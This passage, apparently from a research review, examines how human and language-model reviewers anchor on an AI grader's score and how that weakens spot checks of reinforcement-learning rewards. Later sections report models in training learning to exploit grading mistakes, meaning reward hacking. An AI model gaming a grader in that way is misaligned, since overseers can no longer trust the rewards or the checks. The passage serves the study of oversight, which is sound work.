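An AI can also point out flaws and leave the verdict to the reviewer. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an early success in which people who read a model's critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people without them. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), a small open model correctly answered 46.1% of a set of Chinese mathematics exam questions. People answering the questions themselves were less accurate than the model, but people who critiqued its answers judged 53.1% correctly, and people who critiqued its critiques judged 56.3% correctly.

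A critique that helps a reviewer find flaws can also influence her rating. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small trial in which four people rated a conference submission based on an AI's critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original four reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique contained no score, but it may still have pulled the ratings together. With so few people, the closeness could also be chance, and reasonable people would also agree more after seeing the same list of flaws.

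### From a verdict to a score

These experiments show that people judging AI outputs are drawn toward another AI's wrong conclusions, even when warned or paid for accuracy. But a true-or-false answer, like a mammogram category, does not show how much a rater's opinion changed. A rater whose confidence that a sentence is inaccurate drops from 95% to 60% still calls it inaccurate, while a score out of ten could show the change.

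The confidence figure in "Accurate, 60%" describes how likely the sentence is to be accurate, not how good it is, and the fact-checkers couldn't copy the 60% into their own answer. In the joke experiments, a prediction influenced readers' ratings more when it had the same format as the rating, so showing reviewers a score while they enter their own might have a stronger effect than this figure did.

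Even when people give probabilities, weight of advice can't be calculated directly from a verdict, because a verdict is not a number. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the typical probability people gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. The weight is 0.6 if the answer is treated as a displayed 100%, and about 1.3 if it is treated as 75%, the model's actual accuracy.

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve people with teaching experience rated educational videos from 1 to 5 on several criteria, then saw a language-model judge's numeric scores and reasons and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the judge's scores by at least two points. Raters objected to 29% of the altered scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They also objected to 10% of the scores that were about right.

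The size of an error can therefore help people spot a wrong score, but not a wrong verdict. The same pattern suggests that people would miss most errors of a single point. Whether raters objected to a score also had little to do with whether they changed their own rating. They revised 21% of their ratings when shown an altered score and 17% when shown a correct one, and most revisions made after seeing an altered score did not move toward the error. But they had already committed to a rating before seeing the score, so this is weak evidence about reviewers who see the score first.

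## Rating first and seeing the score afterwards

The usual remedy for anchoring is to have the reviewer enter a rating before seeing the grader's score, then let her revise it. The form keeps both ratings. Suppose she enters a 4, sees that the grader gave an 8, and changes her rating to 6. The 4 should be used for a spot check, because the grader had no influence on it, but the 6 may be preferable as an estimate of the answer's quality. Most experiments on this procedure analyse the final ratings, so they provide more evidence about revised ratings than about initial ones.

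### Radiologists who made a diagnosis first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders in an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist looked at the same 40 X-rays of dogs and recorded which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI system gave each finding a confidence score, and a red triangle flagged those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags from the start. The other eight recorded their diagnoses for each image first, then saw the scores and flags and could change their answers. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 experts who had read the image earlier had reported it.

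| Measure | AI output shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnoses that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |
| Average time per image | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |

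("Clearer findings" are those on which the researchers expected experts to disagree least.)

The differences in the first two rows are small and statistically significant only by the lenient standard Fogliato and colleagues used, a one-sided test with a threshold of 10%. A better test compares findings just above and just below the flags' cut-off of 60% AI confidence, which should be similar except that only those above it had a red triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once reported 48% of the findings just above the cut-off and 20% of those just below, a jump of 28 points. In the group that diagnosed first, the jump was 15 points. That group changed few diagnoses after seeing the flags, so most of its jump probably reflects real differences between the findings. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a fairer estimate of how much the flags influenced the radiologists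 who saw them at once.

Radiologists who had already committed to a diagnosis revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. Their first diagnoses must therefore have matched the AI's about 88% of the time. The other group, which saw the AI's output at once, matched it 91% of the time. If that group would have matched it 88% of the time without help, seeing the output at once changed roughly a fifth of the diagnoses that would have conflicted with it. This estimate is rough because the percentages are rounded and the groups were small.

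Accuracy is a poor measure in this experiment because only 7% of the findings were present. A radiologist who marked everything absent would have been right 93% of the time, more often than either group. On the clearer findings, the group that saw the AI's output immediately did slightly better when the AI was right and slightly worse when it was wrong. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but the four-point difference when the AI was wrong could easily be due to chance.

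The order also seemed to matter less for findings that needed urgent care. The two groups reported 67% and 65% of the urgent findings that the AI flagged, compared with 76% and 65% of the other flagged findings. The researchers had not planned this comparison. The smaller difference may mean that radiologists examined the urgent findings carefully whatever the AI's output was.

Earlier experiments with lay people, which Fogliato and colleagues review, had mixed results. Committing to an answer before seeing the advice slightly improved accuracy in one, made no detectable difference in another and reduced reliance on wrong advice in a third. Committing first also doesn't always make people unwilling to change their answers. The general practitioners gave a risk estimate first and still moved, on average, more than halfway to the calculator's result. Their answers were percentages, which are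 easier to adjust than a present-or-absent diagnosis.

### Essay graders who revised their scores

In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) used the procedure with numeric scores. Ten university students who planned to become teachers and five experienced teachers graded 50 English essays by Chinese high school students, giving overall scores from 0 to 20. After grading all the essays alone, they saw an automated grader's scores, confidence and explanations, and could revise their own scores.

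The researchers built the grader by fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B, a small open model from 2024, on essays from the same exams. The base model is far weaker than current ones, but after this training the grader did better at the task than GPT-4 did when given a few examples.

Xiao and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with teachers' original scores for the essays, using quadratic weighted kappa. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap.

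| Graders | Alone | After seeing the grader's output |
|---|---|---|
| Ten novices | 0.526 | 0.661 |
| Five experienced teachers | 0.712 | 0.773 |
| Automated grader | 0.730 | – |

The novices improved substantially, but they would have done better by copying every one of the grader's scores. The experienced teachers did better than both the grader and their own first attempt, though with only five of them the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Xiao and colleagues conclude that the grader's help raised novices to the level of experts, because the gap between 0.661 and 0.712 was not significant either. But with so few people, a real gap of that size could easily go undetected.

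People who commit to a score first can therefore still benefit from seeing a grader's output. The study can't show whether they benefit more or less than people who see it from the start, because it had no such group. Nobody graded the essays twice without the grader either, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look. The grader was also trained to imitate the kind of teachers whose scores served as the standard, so moving toward its scores would raise agreement with those teachers even where they were too strict or too generous.

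### Do reviewers anchor on their own first rating?

A reviewer who rates first might anchor on her own number instead. People who submit computer science papers often suspect this of their reviewers, who can change their scores after reading the authors' reply but seldom do. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomised trial with 108 researchers, most of them PhD students, reported in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*.

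Each participant reviewed the same invented paper, about a tool that detects untrustworthy products on shopping websites. The paper showed its main result in an animated graph. Half the participants saw the full animation, in which the tool raised a score from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other half saw only a frozen frame, in which the score rose from 2.21 to 2.23.

The experimenters had told everyone that the study was about new kinds of media in papers, and the review form asked for comments on animated figures. People in the frozen group answered that they hadn't seen any. The experimenter, who had secretly replaced the graph on the website, acted surprised and asked them to reload the page. They then saw the animation and could revise their scores. Because the problem looked like a technical fault, they had no reason to mark the authors down for it. Nobody guessed the purpose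 of the trial closely enough to be excluded.

If reviewers anchor on their first scores, their revised scores should stay below those of people who saw the animation from the start. Liu and colleagues compared the groups using A, the probability that a randomly chosen score from the animation group is higher than one from the frozen group, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means neither group tends to score higher. For overall scores, A was 0.586 before the revision and 0.505 after it. The frozen group's average rose from 5.52 to 5.91 out of 10, compared with 6.04 in the animation group.

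The trial thus found no evidence of anchoring, but it does little to rule anchoring out. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.505 runs from 0.398 to 0.611, which includes the 0.586 from before the revision, so the result is compatible with reviewers having kept the whole original gap in overall scores. Liu and colleagues had aimed to detect a difference of 0.25 points, but scores varied more than they had expected. With the actual variation, by a standard calculation, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 points. The frozen graph had lowered the average by only about 0.5 points, so the trial would probably have missed even complete anchoring.

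The scores for how well the paper's evidence supported its conclusions are more informative, because the graph affected them directly. For these scores, A fell from 0.638 to 0.486 after the revision, and the new interval (0.384 to 0.589) excludes the old value. Reviewers probably corrected much of that gap. The 13 least confident participants in the frozen group still gave lower overall scores than their counterparts (5.62 compared with 6.15), but with so few people this is only a reason to look again.

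The animation gave people new evidence, and the technical fault let them change their scores without admitting a mistake. A reviewer who sees a grader's score gets only another opinion about an answer she has already read. When the AI's diagnosis differed from theirs, the veterinary radiologists usually kept their own, even though the AI was more accurate. Such stubbornness can make the final rating worse, but it doesn't affect the first rating, which is the one a spot check should use.

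### Errors that remain after the AI has gone

A first rating is independent only if the reviewer hasn't already picked up the grader's biases. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had people decide whether images of cells showed an invented disease. An image was positive if most of its cells were a certain colour. A simulated AI labelled most images correctly but was always wrong about one type, in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light.

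In one experiment, 98 people classified 40 images with the AI's label on the screen and then 40 without it. They got 37% of the critical images wrong with the label and 33% without it, while people who had not yet seen the AI's labels got only 7% wrong. In another experiment, the error rate fell further, from 35% to 18%, once the labels disappeared, but people who had never seen them got only 5% wrong.

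People also extended the error to images they had no way of classifying, in which exactly half the cells were dark. Of five such images, people who had worked with the AI gave an average of 3.7 the label that the AI had wrongly given to the critical type. The average was 2.7 for people who had only worked unaided.

Another 99 people worked without the AI first, but their error rate on the critical images still rose from 7% to 37% when the labels appeared. They saw each label together with its image, so the result shows that practising alone is not enough protection, but not whether committing to an answer on each image before seeing its label would have helped.

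The task was artificial, and the unaided part followed immediately, so it is unclear how long such errors last or whether they affect people who know their subject well. Some participants may also have taken a consistent mistake for a correction to the rule. Similarly, a reviewer doing spot checks who has seen hundreds of high scores for long, confident answers may come to treat length and confidence as part of the standard, and hiding the next score won't undo that.

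The order of the work matters for the same reason. If the form reveals the automated grader's score after each answer, as Fogliato and colleagues' interface did after each image, the reviewer learns more about the grader as she goes, and her first ratings of later answers may become less independent. The essay graders avoided this problem by scoring all 50 essays before they saw any of the automated grader's scores. For a spot check, choosing reviewers who haven't worked with the automated grader before would be safer still.

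### Warnings, counterarguments, money and time

Other remedies are meant to help reviewers resist a score that stays on the screen. Warnings, one such remedy, have worked poorly. Many of the fact-checkers followed the AI's wrong verdicts despite on-screen warnings. In the Vicente and Matute experiment in which errors barely decreased, 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice. Evidently, people can know that an adviser is sometimes wrong without knowing when to ignore it.

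Asking people why the number might be wrong has more support. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer report that experts in a real-world setting were less affected by an anchor when they first listed arguments against it. The pooled anchoring experiments also show weaker effects when people had help resisting the number. The method reduces anchoring but doesn't remove it, and someone has to prompt the reviewer each time. It could also cause the opposite error, since a reviewer who must always argue against the grader may mark down answers that deserved their high scores.

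Paying people more seems to do little to reduce anchoring. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested 1,236 students in Nairobi on several well-known errors of judgment, including anchoring. Students in the anchoring task first compared an unknown quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, with a number near 20 or 80, chosen by the last digit of their phone number. The correlation between this anchor and their estimates ranged from 0.38 to 0.60 across questions.

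Some students could earn a bonus of about $1.30 for an answer close to the truth, and others about $130, which was more than the typical participant's monthly income. The larger bonus made students spend about 40% longer on the tasks but did not significantly improve their answers to the anchoring questions. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and students to predict the results, and these forecasters expected the larger bonus to improve performance by an average of 25% across the tasks.

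People who don't know how far away Jupiter is can't improve their guess much by trying harder. A reviewer can reread the answer or look up a citation, so a large bonus might improve her accuracy more. But the fact-checkers could search the web, and they still followed wrong verdicts when offered a smaller bonus.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) provides the main evidence for giving people more time. In its first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. The researchers had reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions. Participants rejected these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

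That looks like a large benefit, although the confidence interval for the trend runs from almost no effect to nearly twice the estimate. It is also unclear whether the extra time weakened anchoring. Ten seconds is barely enough to read ten facts, so people working without an AI would probably have improved with more time too, but the experiment didn't include such a group. Time limits made no clear difference to anchoring in the trivia experiments described earlier, and the evidence from the pathologists' countdown was ambiguous.

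A second experiment, with 479 people, did include a group that worked without the AI. This time the AI lacked three of the ten facts, so people had a real chance of correcting it. Some groups had more time when the AI's confidence was low, and one of those groups also saw whether its confidence was low or high.

| Group | Time when the AI was unsure | Correct when the AI was unsure and wrong | Correct overall |
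|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| AI, same time for every case | 18 seconds | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 17.5 seconds on average | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 25 seconds | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 seconds | 43.8% | 61.9% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference here. People with 25 seconds and no AI caught 61.8% of these errors, while people with 25 seconds and the AI's prediction caught 37.5%. Telling them when the AI was unsure closed about a quarter of that gap. Rastogi and colleagues present this as a successful way to reduce anchoring, and it was the best of the four displays. But not showing the AI's prediction worked far better for finding its errors, and it did not lower overall accuracy in this experiment.

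### What hiding the score costs

Hiding the score can make the work slower. The two groups of veterinary radiologists took almost the same time on average, but individual times varied so much that the researchers could have missed a slowdown of more than a minute per image from committing to an answer first. In some of the annotation projects described earlier, suggestions cut working time by between a third and a half, and a team labeling a whole data set may not want to give up that saving. For a spot check, which covers only a sample, reviewing fewer items independently may be more useful than reviewing more with the scores in view.

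The other drawback is lower accuracy if a project keeps only the reviewer's independent ratings. In the earlier example, where the reviewer's error variance R was 4 and the grader's error variance G was 1, the best combination of their scores had an error variance of 0.8. The project can avoid this loss by hiding the grader's score from the reviewer and having a program combine the two scores afterwards.

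The program needs estimates of R and G, and independent ratings can supply them. Suppose two equally accurate reviewers rate the same answers without seeing any scores. If all the errors are unrelated, then

variance of the difference between the two reviewers = 2R

variance of the difference between a reviewer and the grader = R + G.

With the figures above, these variances would be 8 and 5. Half of 8 gives R = 4, subtracting that from 5 gives G = 1, and the best weight on the grader's score is 4/5. A reviewer who sees the score has to guess this weight. The novice essay graders evidently set theirs too low, since their final scores were less accurate than the automated grader's. The calculation is wrong if reviewers and grader share weaknesses, but reviewers who see the score would be no better at correcting for that.

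A formula can't detect something in the answer that the reviewer overlooked. Some of the veterinary radiologists said the AI had helped them find minor problems, and a grader's explanation might do the same for a reviewer. The chance of catching such oversights is the main reason to show her the score after she has recorded her first rating. To save time, a project could show it only where the two ratings are far apart and ask her to explain any change to her rating.

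Reviewers may not like the procedure. The radiologists who diagnosed first found the AI useful on about half as many images as the others, and felt it slowed them down more, even though the recorded times were similar. They also seemed less willing to use it in their daily work, with an average rating of 3.2 out of 7 compared with 4.2, though that difference could be due to chance. Someone who has just finished a diagnosis has to reconsider it in light of the AI's, and may see this as extra work with little benefit.

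## How far a language-model grader's score would bias checks of reinforcement-learning rewards

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people check reinforcement-learning rewards with the grader's score randomly shown or hidden. The large AI laboratories also don't seem to have said publicly whether their own reviewers see the score. Any figure for the bias in these checks is therefore an estimate that has to combine the anchoring effect measured in other tasks with a calculation of what a spot check needs to detect.

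Some researchers hide the scores from human raters when they validate a language-model grader. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people who had not seen the grader's scores rated a sample of work that participants had produced with AI models. The grader's averages were higher than the raters', at 3.85 versus 3.52 for work produced with GPT models and 3.56 versus 3.40 for work produced with Claude models. If the raters had seen the scores and moved halfway toward them, the gaps of 0.33 and 0.16 points would have shrunk to about 0.17 and 0.08.

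*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of language models' biases in international conflicts, hid the graders' assessments from its two annotators to avoid anchoring. On the half of the sample chosen for disagreement, the annotators agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.67, but with a Claude grader at only 0.24. Hiding the scores also makes high agreement with the graders more credible. In *SecRespond* (2026), which tests AI agents on responding to computer break-ins, a security expert who hadn't seen the graders' results came within one point of them on 98% of the items.

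Published checks of an actual training reward are harder to find. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model learned to produce counterexamples to mathematical statements, and small programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro decided which ones earned a reward. One of the researchers independently judged 177 of the model's outputs, agreeing with the programs on 99 of the 101 they had accepted and 74 of the 76 they had rejected. This is reassuring, but with two errors in 101, the true rate of false acceptance could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The result also depends on the judgments being independent. If a reviewer saw the verdicts and went along with half of the mistaken ones, the programs would be wrong twice as often as the count suggested.

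### The nearest evidence

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) comes closest to the missing experiment, because people checked a language model's grades of AI-written text. Assessors judged whether a cited passage supported a sentence fully, partly or not at all. On 22 topics, they judged without seeing GPT-4o's labels and matched them exactly 56% of the time. On 14 other topics, they edited GPT-4o's labels, and their final labels matched the originals 72.1% of the time. If the two sets of topics were equally hard, seeing the labels removed about 37% of the disagreements.

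The most serious disagreements, in which GPT-4o's label was full support and the assessor's was none, did not become rarer. They made up 5.9% of the judgments made from scratch and 6.3% of the edited ones. The reduction in disagreement came from cases that GPT-4o had labelled as partial support. Assessors seem to have kept their clear objections and deferred to GPT-4o on borderline cases, which would make anchoring less of a problem for a spot check that only has to catch gross errors.

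The larger TREC experiment by Upadhyay and colleagues had a similar result. Assessors who could see GPT-4o's grades received the passages grouped by grade, with a note giving the grade for each group. GPT-4o's grades were usually more generous than the assessors'. Assessors gave a 2 to about 43% of the passages GPT-4o had graded 3 when they could not see its grades, and to about 30% when they could. (These percentages are calculated from the paper's counts and rounded averages.) The topics differed here too, so some of the drop may not be due to anchoring.

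Some evidence also weighs against a strong effect. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), professional translators marked errors in German translations and then scored each translation from 0 to 100. Some translators started from errors that a GPT-4 grader had already marked, but they saw no score from it. The researchers garbled part of some translations and made sure the grader's marks did not cover that part. Translators with the grader's marks still found the garbled part 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those working alone.

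Translators who saw the marks scored the garbled version below the original in 76% of cases, compared with 86% for translators working alone. The garbling was crude (one sentence ended in "squirrels are never"), so the test shows that translators were paying attention but doesn't show that they would notice a subtle mistake. Zouhar and colleagues advise against using their method to evaluate the grader itself.

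### How a true gap becomes a smaller recorded one

Let h be the reviewer's independent rating, a the displayed score and w the weight of advice. Her final rating is

f = (1 − w) × h + w × a.

Subtracting a from both sides gives

f − a = (1 − w) × (h − a).

As with the film ratings, the recorded gap is 1 − w times the true gap. Suppose the grader gives an answer 9 and the reviewer would have given it 6 without seeing that score. If w is 0.5, she gives it 7.5, and the gap falls from 3 points to 1.5. Developers who investigate only answers where the rating and the score differ by at least 2 points would miss this one.

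The right value of w for this task is unknown, but a range from 0.2 to 0.5 seems reasonable. The radiologists moved about 0.2 of the way toward an AI's probabilities for chest X-rays, the joke readers moved about 0.35 of the way toward a predicted rating, and the general practitioners moved a little over halfway toward a risk calculator's estimate.

| w | Recorded gap when the true gap is 3 | Smallest true gap that a 2-point rule flags | Answers flagged | Mean squared gap, compared with w = 0 |
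|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 32% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 21% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 15% | 49% |
| 0.35 | 1.95 | 3.1 | 12% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 5% | 25% |

("True gap" here means the gap between the displayed score and the independent rating. The fourth column assumes that these gaps follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points.)

If reviewers move their scores halfway toward the grader's, the typical gap between the two halves, but the number of answers flagged by a fixed cutoff falls to about a seventh, because large gaps are rare to begin with. A developer who saw 5% of answers flagged instead of 32% could easily conclude that the grader was ready for use.

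Correcting for the reviewers' own errors can make the bias worse. If reviewer and grader errors are unrelated and average zero, the mean squared gap between their scores is the reviewer's error variance, R, plus the grader's, G, so subtracting R leaves G. If R is 1 and G is 4, the grader typically misses by two points. Independent ratings would give a mean squared gap of 5, and subtracting 1 gives the correct value of G. With a w of 0.5, the recorded gap is 1.25, and subtracting 1 leaves 0.25, so the grader appears to miss by half a point instead of two.

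### Everyone moves a little, or some people copy

The formula assumes that every reviewer moves the same share of the way, w, toward the grader's score, in which case the damage is partly reversible. Suppose the grader overrates answers by 1 point on average and the gaps have a standard deviation of 2. With 100 independent ratings, the standard error of the average gap is 0.2, so the bias is five standard errors from zero. A uniform pull of w = 0.5 halves both the average gap and its standard error, so a significance test still detects the bias. A developer who knows w can recover the original gap by dividing the observed gap by 1 − w.

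Both of these depend on the pull adding no noise. If seeing a score also made reviewers less consistent, adding random variation with a standard deviation of 1 point, the bias would be only about 3.5 standard errors from zero. Correcting for w also requires knowing its true value. If w is 0.5 and the developer assumes 0.3, an overrating of 1 point would be estimated as 0.71 points. A significance test can only show whether there is a bias, not how large it is. A developer who tolerates a bias of up to 0.75 points would reject this grader based on independent ratings but accept it based on anchored ones.

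An average w of 0.5 can also arise when half the reviewers adopt the displayed score and half ignore it. The general practitioners fell between this split and a uniform w of 0.5, since more than half of their responses either kept the doctor's own estimate or adopted the calculator's. The table compares the two extremes for a grader that overrates answers by 1 point on average.

| | No pull | Everyone moves halfway | Half copy, half ignore |
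|---|---|---|---|
| Average overrating recorded | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of recorded gaps | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Standard errors from zero (100 ratings) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 3-point errors flagged | all | none | half |
| 5-point errors flagged | all | all | half |

Copying makes the average bias harder to detect, but it leaves half of the 3-point errors visible, all of which a uniform pull would hide. For 5-point errors the order reverses. (A form that accepts only whole numbers blurs the contrast, because the reviewer who means 7.5 has to enter 7 or 8, and a 7 would trigger the rule.)

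As with the teachers' grades, a second reviewer helps more against copying than against a uniform pull. If each reviewer copies at random half the time, at least one of two reviewers will flag three quarters of the 3-point errors. But a second reviewer doesn't help if everyone copies on the same answers, such as long proofs that nobody wants to read closely. Developers can get some idea from existing records of whether their reviewers are copying or being pulled uniformly, because copying produces an unusual number of ratings that match the grader's score exactly.

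### Training looks for the grader's mistakes

The arithmetic so far would apply to any audit of a grader. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because high rewards are more likely than low ones to be too high.

This is true even before training begins, and even if the grader is right on average. Suppose the true quality of a model's answers averages 5 out of 10, with a variance of Q, and the grader's errors are unrelated to quality, with a variance of G. If both follow bell curves, the average overrating among answers that receive a score of a is

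G / (Q + G) × (a − 5).

If Q and G are both 4, answers that score 9 deserve a 7 on average. Some are excellent, but others are decent answers that the grader mistakenly scored too high.

In a random sample of all the answers, the overrated and underrated ones cancel out, so the average error is zero and anchoring doesn't change it. But the answers that score 9 are overrated by 2 points on average, and with a w of 0.5, reviewers would measure that error as only 1 point. Developers most need to check these answers because training makes answers like them more common. Underrated answers become rarer because the model learns to avoid them.

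*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested this asymmetry by training a small language model on problems about access rules, whose correct answers a program could compute exactly. The model learned to exploit grading mistakes in its favour, while mistakes against it only diluted the training signal. The paper therefore recommends a grader that errs on the strict side if some error is unavoidable. Its measurements come mainly from one small model and one family of tasks, so the effect may differ in size for large models.

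The grader in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) checks only the last part of an answer that has several parts. Every correct answer passes, but so does any wrong answer whose last part is right. The training method compares several answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all the answers pass, they all have the average reward and training changes nothing. A wrong answer that passes gets the same reward as a right one, so more training with that reward won't remove the error. A human reviewer could catch it, but one who sees a pass and confirms that the last part is right may not check the rest.

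Dietz and colleagues describe a similar risk at Valence, a company that offers AI coaching for workplace problems. They warn that using a language-model grader like Valence's as a reward could train the system to satisfy the grader's rules of thumb instead of coaching well. Valence's grader tended to rate the coaching as more effective than people did, so the company uses human labels to correct for this. If people had seen the grader's ratings while labeling, the correction would have been too small.

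### Rewards that are only pass or fail

Many rewards are pass/fail verdicts rather than numeric scores. A reviewer can't move partway toward a verdict, so it is more useful to measure the share of correct objections that reviewers drop when they see the verdict. If that share is c, and reviewers working alone would spot every error, the measured rate of false passes is only 1 − c times the true rate.

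The fact-checking experiment implies a c of about a quarter when raters saw the AI's quotes, explanation and verdict. An older study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), had 58 reviewers, mostly graduate students, choose the better of two chatbot answers. Reviewers whose choice differed from GPT-4's were shown its written judgment and asked if it was reasonable. In these cases, they called the judgment reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their choice 34% of the time.

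That 34% includes changes for the better, and some people might have changed their minds if the screen had only asked them to look again. But these reviewers had already made a choice, and people who see the verdict first may defer to it more often. If 8% of the outputs that a grader passes are wrong, a c of 25% would reduce the recorded error rate to 6%, and a c of 34% would reduce it to 5.3%.

This distortion is milder than the one a uniform pull produces with a 2-point rule, but it can't be detected in individual records. When the grader and the reviewer both record a pass, the record looks the same whether the reviewer agreed or gave in, so lowering a threshold can't recover the lost objections.

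### When the checks are used to improve the grader

Developers may use the reviewers' ratings both to judge the grader and to correct it, either by training it on the ratings or by adding them to its instructions as examples. In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Dietz warns that anchored corrections contaminate the signal meant to fix the grader.

The damage from anchoring depends on when the developers stop adjusting the grader. Suppose the grader overrates a kind of answer by 3 points and w is 0.5. The reviewers record a gap of 1.5, so the developers adjust the grader by 1.5 points, and 1.5 points of error remain. In the next round the reviewers record a gap of 0.75. If the developers accept any gap below 1 point, they stop here, with half the original error still in the reward. More rounds would eventually remove the rest, as with the film ratings, but meanwhile the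 model in training learns to produce more answers of the overrated kind.

Anchored ratings can also lead developers to choose the wrong grader. Suppose an answer deserves a 6, the current grader gives it an 8, and a proposed replacement gives it a 5. The replacement is closer, but a reviewer who sees the 8 and moves halfway toward it rates the answer 7. The current grader is then 1 point from the reviewer's rating and the replacement is 2 points away, so the developers keep the worse grader. The students who corrected parsers' output gave the same kind of advantage to whichever parser they had started from.

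### Why a second model is no clean substitute

A developer who doubts the reviewers could have another language model check the rewards instead, but earlier scores also influence language models. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also presented the text as a revision, with an attempt number and a prior score drawn at random from between 0 and 4.

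Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings in that condition. The reductions ranged from 0.025 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-4.1 at 0.41. With a rating of 4 as the threshold for accepting a text, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell by 14 percentage points and Claude's by 22.

Only part of this is anchoring on a number, because the prompt also indicated that the text had needed several attempts. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 and a single summary, the researchers varied only the prior score, and each additional point raised the rating by about 0.27, close to the effect on people in the film and joke experiments. Telling the model to disregard the earlier score reduced this effect to about zero, but its ratings were still 0.46 points lower than when the prompt contained no history. Asking it to reason step by step increased the reduction from 0.43 points to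 0.63.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used real messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content. GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. In another set, it judged 167 messages correctly on its own, but switched to a wrong label on 17 of them (10%) when the researchers put that label in the prompt. With a warning in the prompt, 7 of 163 correct judgments changed, so the warning worked better here than with the summary.

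Newer models than these may be less prone to anchoring. Every prior score was also below 4, so the experiment can't show whether a high score would pull a model's rating up, which is the direction that matters for overrated answers. Anchoring is at least simpler to prevent in models than in people, because the developer can leave the earlier score out of the prompt and the second model doesn't remember how the grader scored earlier answers.

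A model that never sees the score may still make the same mistakes as the grader. In the translation experiment, the GPT-4 grader ranked a GPT-4 translation system first, and so did the translators who started from its error marks. That system may have been the best, but Zouhar and colleagues treat the result as a sign of bias and suggest using different models to translate and to mark errors. *SecRespond* used three graders from different companies, and each pair gave the same score to 72% to 75% of the items. Their agreement alone could not rule out a shared bias, so the researchers also needed the security expert.

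### An experiment that would replace the estimate

A laboratory that already runs spot checks could measure w directly. It would take outputs from a model in training that contain errors already known from another source, such as code that fails a hidden test or a proof that a proof checker rejects. For each output, it would randomly assign reviewers to see no score, the real score, the real score plus 2, or the real score minus 2. Reviewers would then rate the output on the grader's scale.

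The two altered displays differ by 4 points, so a pull of w should make the average ratings in those groups differ by 4w. As in the joke experiment, random assignment makes it unnecessary to know what each reviewer would have said alone. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the number of ratings per group that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is

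n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / (4w)².

This is about 392 for a w of 0.1, but only about 44 for a w of 0.3. Planning for 0.1 makes sense because a pull that small would do little harm, since the 2-point rule would still flag any true gap above about 2.2.

The 392 ratings have to be independent. If each reviewer rates ten outputs, and any two of her ratings have a correlation of 0.05 because she is generally strict or lenient, the number needed rises to about 570. High-scoring outputs matter most, but on a scale from 1 to 10 the display can't add 2 points to a score of 9. For those outputs, the laboratory could compare the real score with the lowered one, but the displays would then differ by only 2 points, which quadruples the sample to about 1,570 per group.

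Comparing the group that sees no score with the group that sees the real score would show how anchoring affects the share of known errors that reviewers flag. Detecting a fall in that share from 60% to 50% would take about 384 ratings of known errors in each group. This part of the design is close to what Dietz and colleagues propose for measuring rubber-stamping, and it would work equally well for pass-or-fail rewards. The errors should include subtle ones, which the annotators who checked emissions figures mostly missed.

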